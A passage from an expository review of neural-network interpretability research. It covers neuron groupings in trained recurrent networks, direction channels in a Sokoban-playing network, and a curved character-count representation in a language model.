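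The learning method can also change the groups. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained networks of threshold units to judge one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. They sorted the units into those active when the relevant signal was positive, when it was negative, in both cases, or in neither. The positive and negative groups were about equal in size after reinforcement learning but usually unequal after supervised learning, which uses the correct answers directly, even though accuracy was similar.

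These four categories cover every combination of being active or silent for the two signs, so any network's units would fit into them. That units fit the categories is therefore not evidence of natural clusters, but the difference in the categories' sizes is informative. The group that was active for both signs contained subgroups with opposite stimulus preferences, which the four labels don't distinguish. In networks trained with reinforcement learning, units in the positive and negative groups excited their own group and inhibited the other, so these labels did match the wiring. Cueva and colleagues used supervised learning, and a heading network trained through rewards might contain a different balance of clockwise and counterclockwise shifters.

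In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) measured how much such groups vary between runs. They trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units to switch between four rhythms, from 4–7 Hz to 30–50 Hz. Every unit began with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, and training could make each unit faster or slower. In the fastest rhythm, the fastest units had much larger oscillations than the others, with an average correlation of −0.82 between time constant and amplitude. In the slowest rhythm, the correlation was only −0.15.

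Yamaguti and Nakamura confirmed the difference with lesions. They held selected units at their average activity, which removed the units' oscillations but kept their average input to the rest of the network. Holding the fastest 10% of units steady eliminated almost all the power of the two fastest rhythms in a typical network, while holding the slowest 10% steady left 96% of the power at 30–50 Hz and 79% at 14–29 Hz. The slowest rhythm collapsed or weakened sharply whichever 10% they chose, so a unit's speed is a much better guide to its role in fast rhythms than in slow ones.

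The overlap between the units used by the two fastest rhythms varied widely across the 20 networks. The correlation between units' amplitudes in the two rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92. A researcher who studied only one network might conclude that the rhythms used substantially different populations of units or almost the same one, depending on the network.

In one network with a large overlap, the rhythm changed when the average activity of units throughout the network shifted, moving the network from a state unstable at 27.7 Hz to one unstable at 34.4 Hz. The same units produced both rhythms, so labelling a unit "14–29 Hz" or "30–50 Hz" would be misleading in that network.

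### Direction channels in a Sokoban network

Interpreting a network element by element has worked unusually well for one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game through reinforcement learning.

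The network has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each. A channel is one kind of unit repeated at every square of the grid, with the same connection weights everywhere. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many represented a planned movement in one direction. For example, high activity in a "box right" channel at a square represents a plan to push a box right from that square.

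| Channel group | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Path of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Path of the player in one direction | 10 |
| Player's next move | 8 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

Even here, only 46 of the 96 channels had fairly specific labels, and some of the location channels represented more than one kind of object. Each direction also had several channels, some for moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others for later moves. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

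In one of two experiments that tested the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels carried over from the previous step but still let them respond to current input. Erasing this memory in all 59 channels that represented paths reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in a random 37 of those channels reduced the share by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels outside the path groups. Since both sets had 37 channels, the number of channels alone can't explain the difference. Cueva and colleagues' lesions didn't rule out that explanation for the compass units.

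In the other experiment, the researchers changed channel activity to make the network choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box-path channels and at least 98.9% of the time with the next-move channels. It worked 53.2% of the time with the player-path channels, which affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box. An earlier method used linear probes, which find patterns across many channels that predict a variable. Interventions with these probes worked 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the player. Single channels were therefore at least as useful as the probes for controlling the network.

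The labels also made the connections easier to understand. Connections within a direction channel extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker connections between direction channels let the path turn. Like the offset connections from shifters to compass units, these connections move activity in a particular direction, but the earlier activity remains, so a path builds up. When a path reaches an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and removes its last few steps, so another path can develop.

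Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to enable the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. They did this by strengthening the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4. They analysed one trained network in detail and found similar channels and connections in four others trained from different random seeds.

Whittington and colleagues' theory doesn't directly explain why these channels have such clear meanings, because their activity can be negative. The architecture probably helps. Each channel is arranged as a map of the board, so training doesn't have to create units for different positions. Learned gates also multiply each channel's activity separately, so rotating the channels into mixtures would change how the network works.

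Its early layers apply two linear operations in a row, with no such nonlinear step between them. The second can undo a rotation made by the first, so the channels between them need not mean anything individually. To interpret these layers, Taufeeque and colleagues combined them and the connections that follow into a single operation. In the recurrent layers, individual channels were meaningful, where a channel is one kind of unit repeated at every position on the board.

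### Counting characters in a language model

Language models can also track a position without landmarks. They receive text as tokens, which are word pieces of varying length, and predict the next token. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, because its input doesn't include the line's width on a page. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings the total to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

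Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line. They used a dictionary of 10 million learned features rather than looking for a counting unit. Each feature is a pattern of activity that a separately trained network uses to describe the model's internal state. Ten of these features depended smoothly on the number of characters in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and features for longer lines covered wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compared these features to place cells, which also respond to a limited range of positions.

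The features overlap, with two or three active at a time, which suggested that they described a continuous shape. The researchers averaged the model's activity at every count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features marked positions along the curve, and combinations of neighbouring features reproduced the positions in between quite accurately.

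A simpler test, such as a linear probe, would have missed the curve. A linear probe could predict the character count from the model's activity with an *R*² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line. The curve is a compromise between a single straight dimension, which makes nearby counts hard to distinguish, and a separate dimension for each count, which would take up too much of the model's capacity.

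Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the curve. When they removed the six dimensions containing it, the model's predictions changed greatly only where the next token was a line break. When they instead replaced the activity in those dimensions for the current count with the average activity for a different count, they changed whether the model started a new line.

To detect the end of a line, the model compares its curve for the current character count with another curve for the line width. Attention heads, the parts of the model that combine information from different places in the text, rotate one curve to align with the other at a particular offset. Each head responds most strongly when the number of characters remaining is within a certain range, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number. The model represents this estimate and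 the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular dimensions, so a weighted sum can determine whether the word fits.

The ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same memory, much as individual compass units and the ring of activity states are in a heading network. The curve makes the calculation easier to follow because there is no need to explain the interactions among many separate features, a burden Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". But finding the curve requires knowing which variable to look for. Their first searches with probes and interventions made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. The learned features helped them find the right ones.

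Compass units, unlike these features, are parts of the network itself, so a researcher can trace a unit's connections or silence it without first training another network to find it. The features also depend partly on the dictionary. The ten character-count features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, but some split into several features for different line widths. The meaningful element in the language model was therefore a curved set of states, and the learned features were convenient coordinates along it.

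This explanation covers one narrow skill. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that such geometric analysis takes researchers a lot of time. It is straightforward for a known continuous variable, such as a character count, but difficult for complex concepts that researchers can't easily describe with a few numbers.
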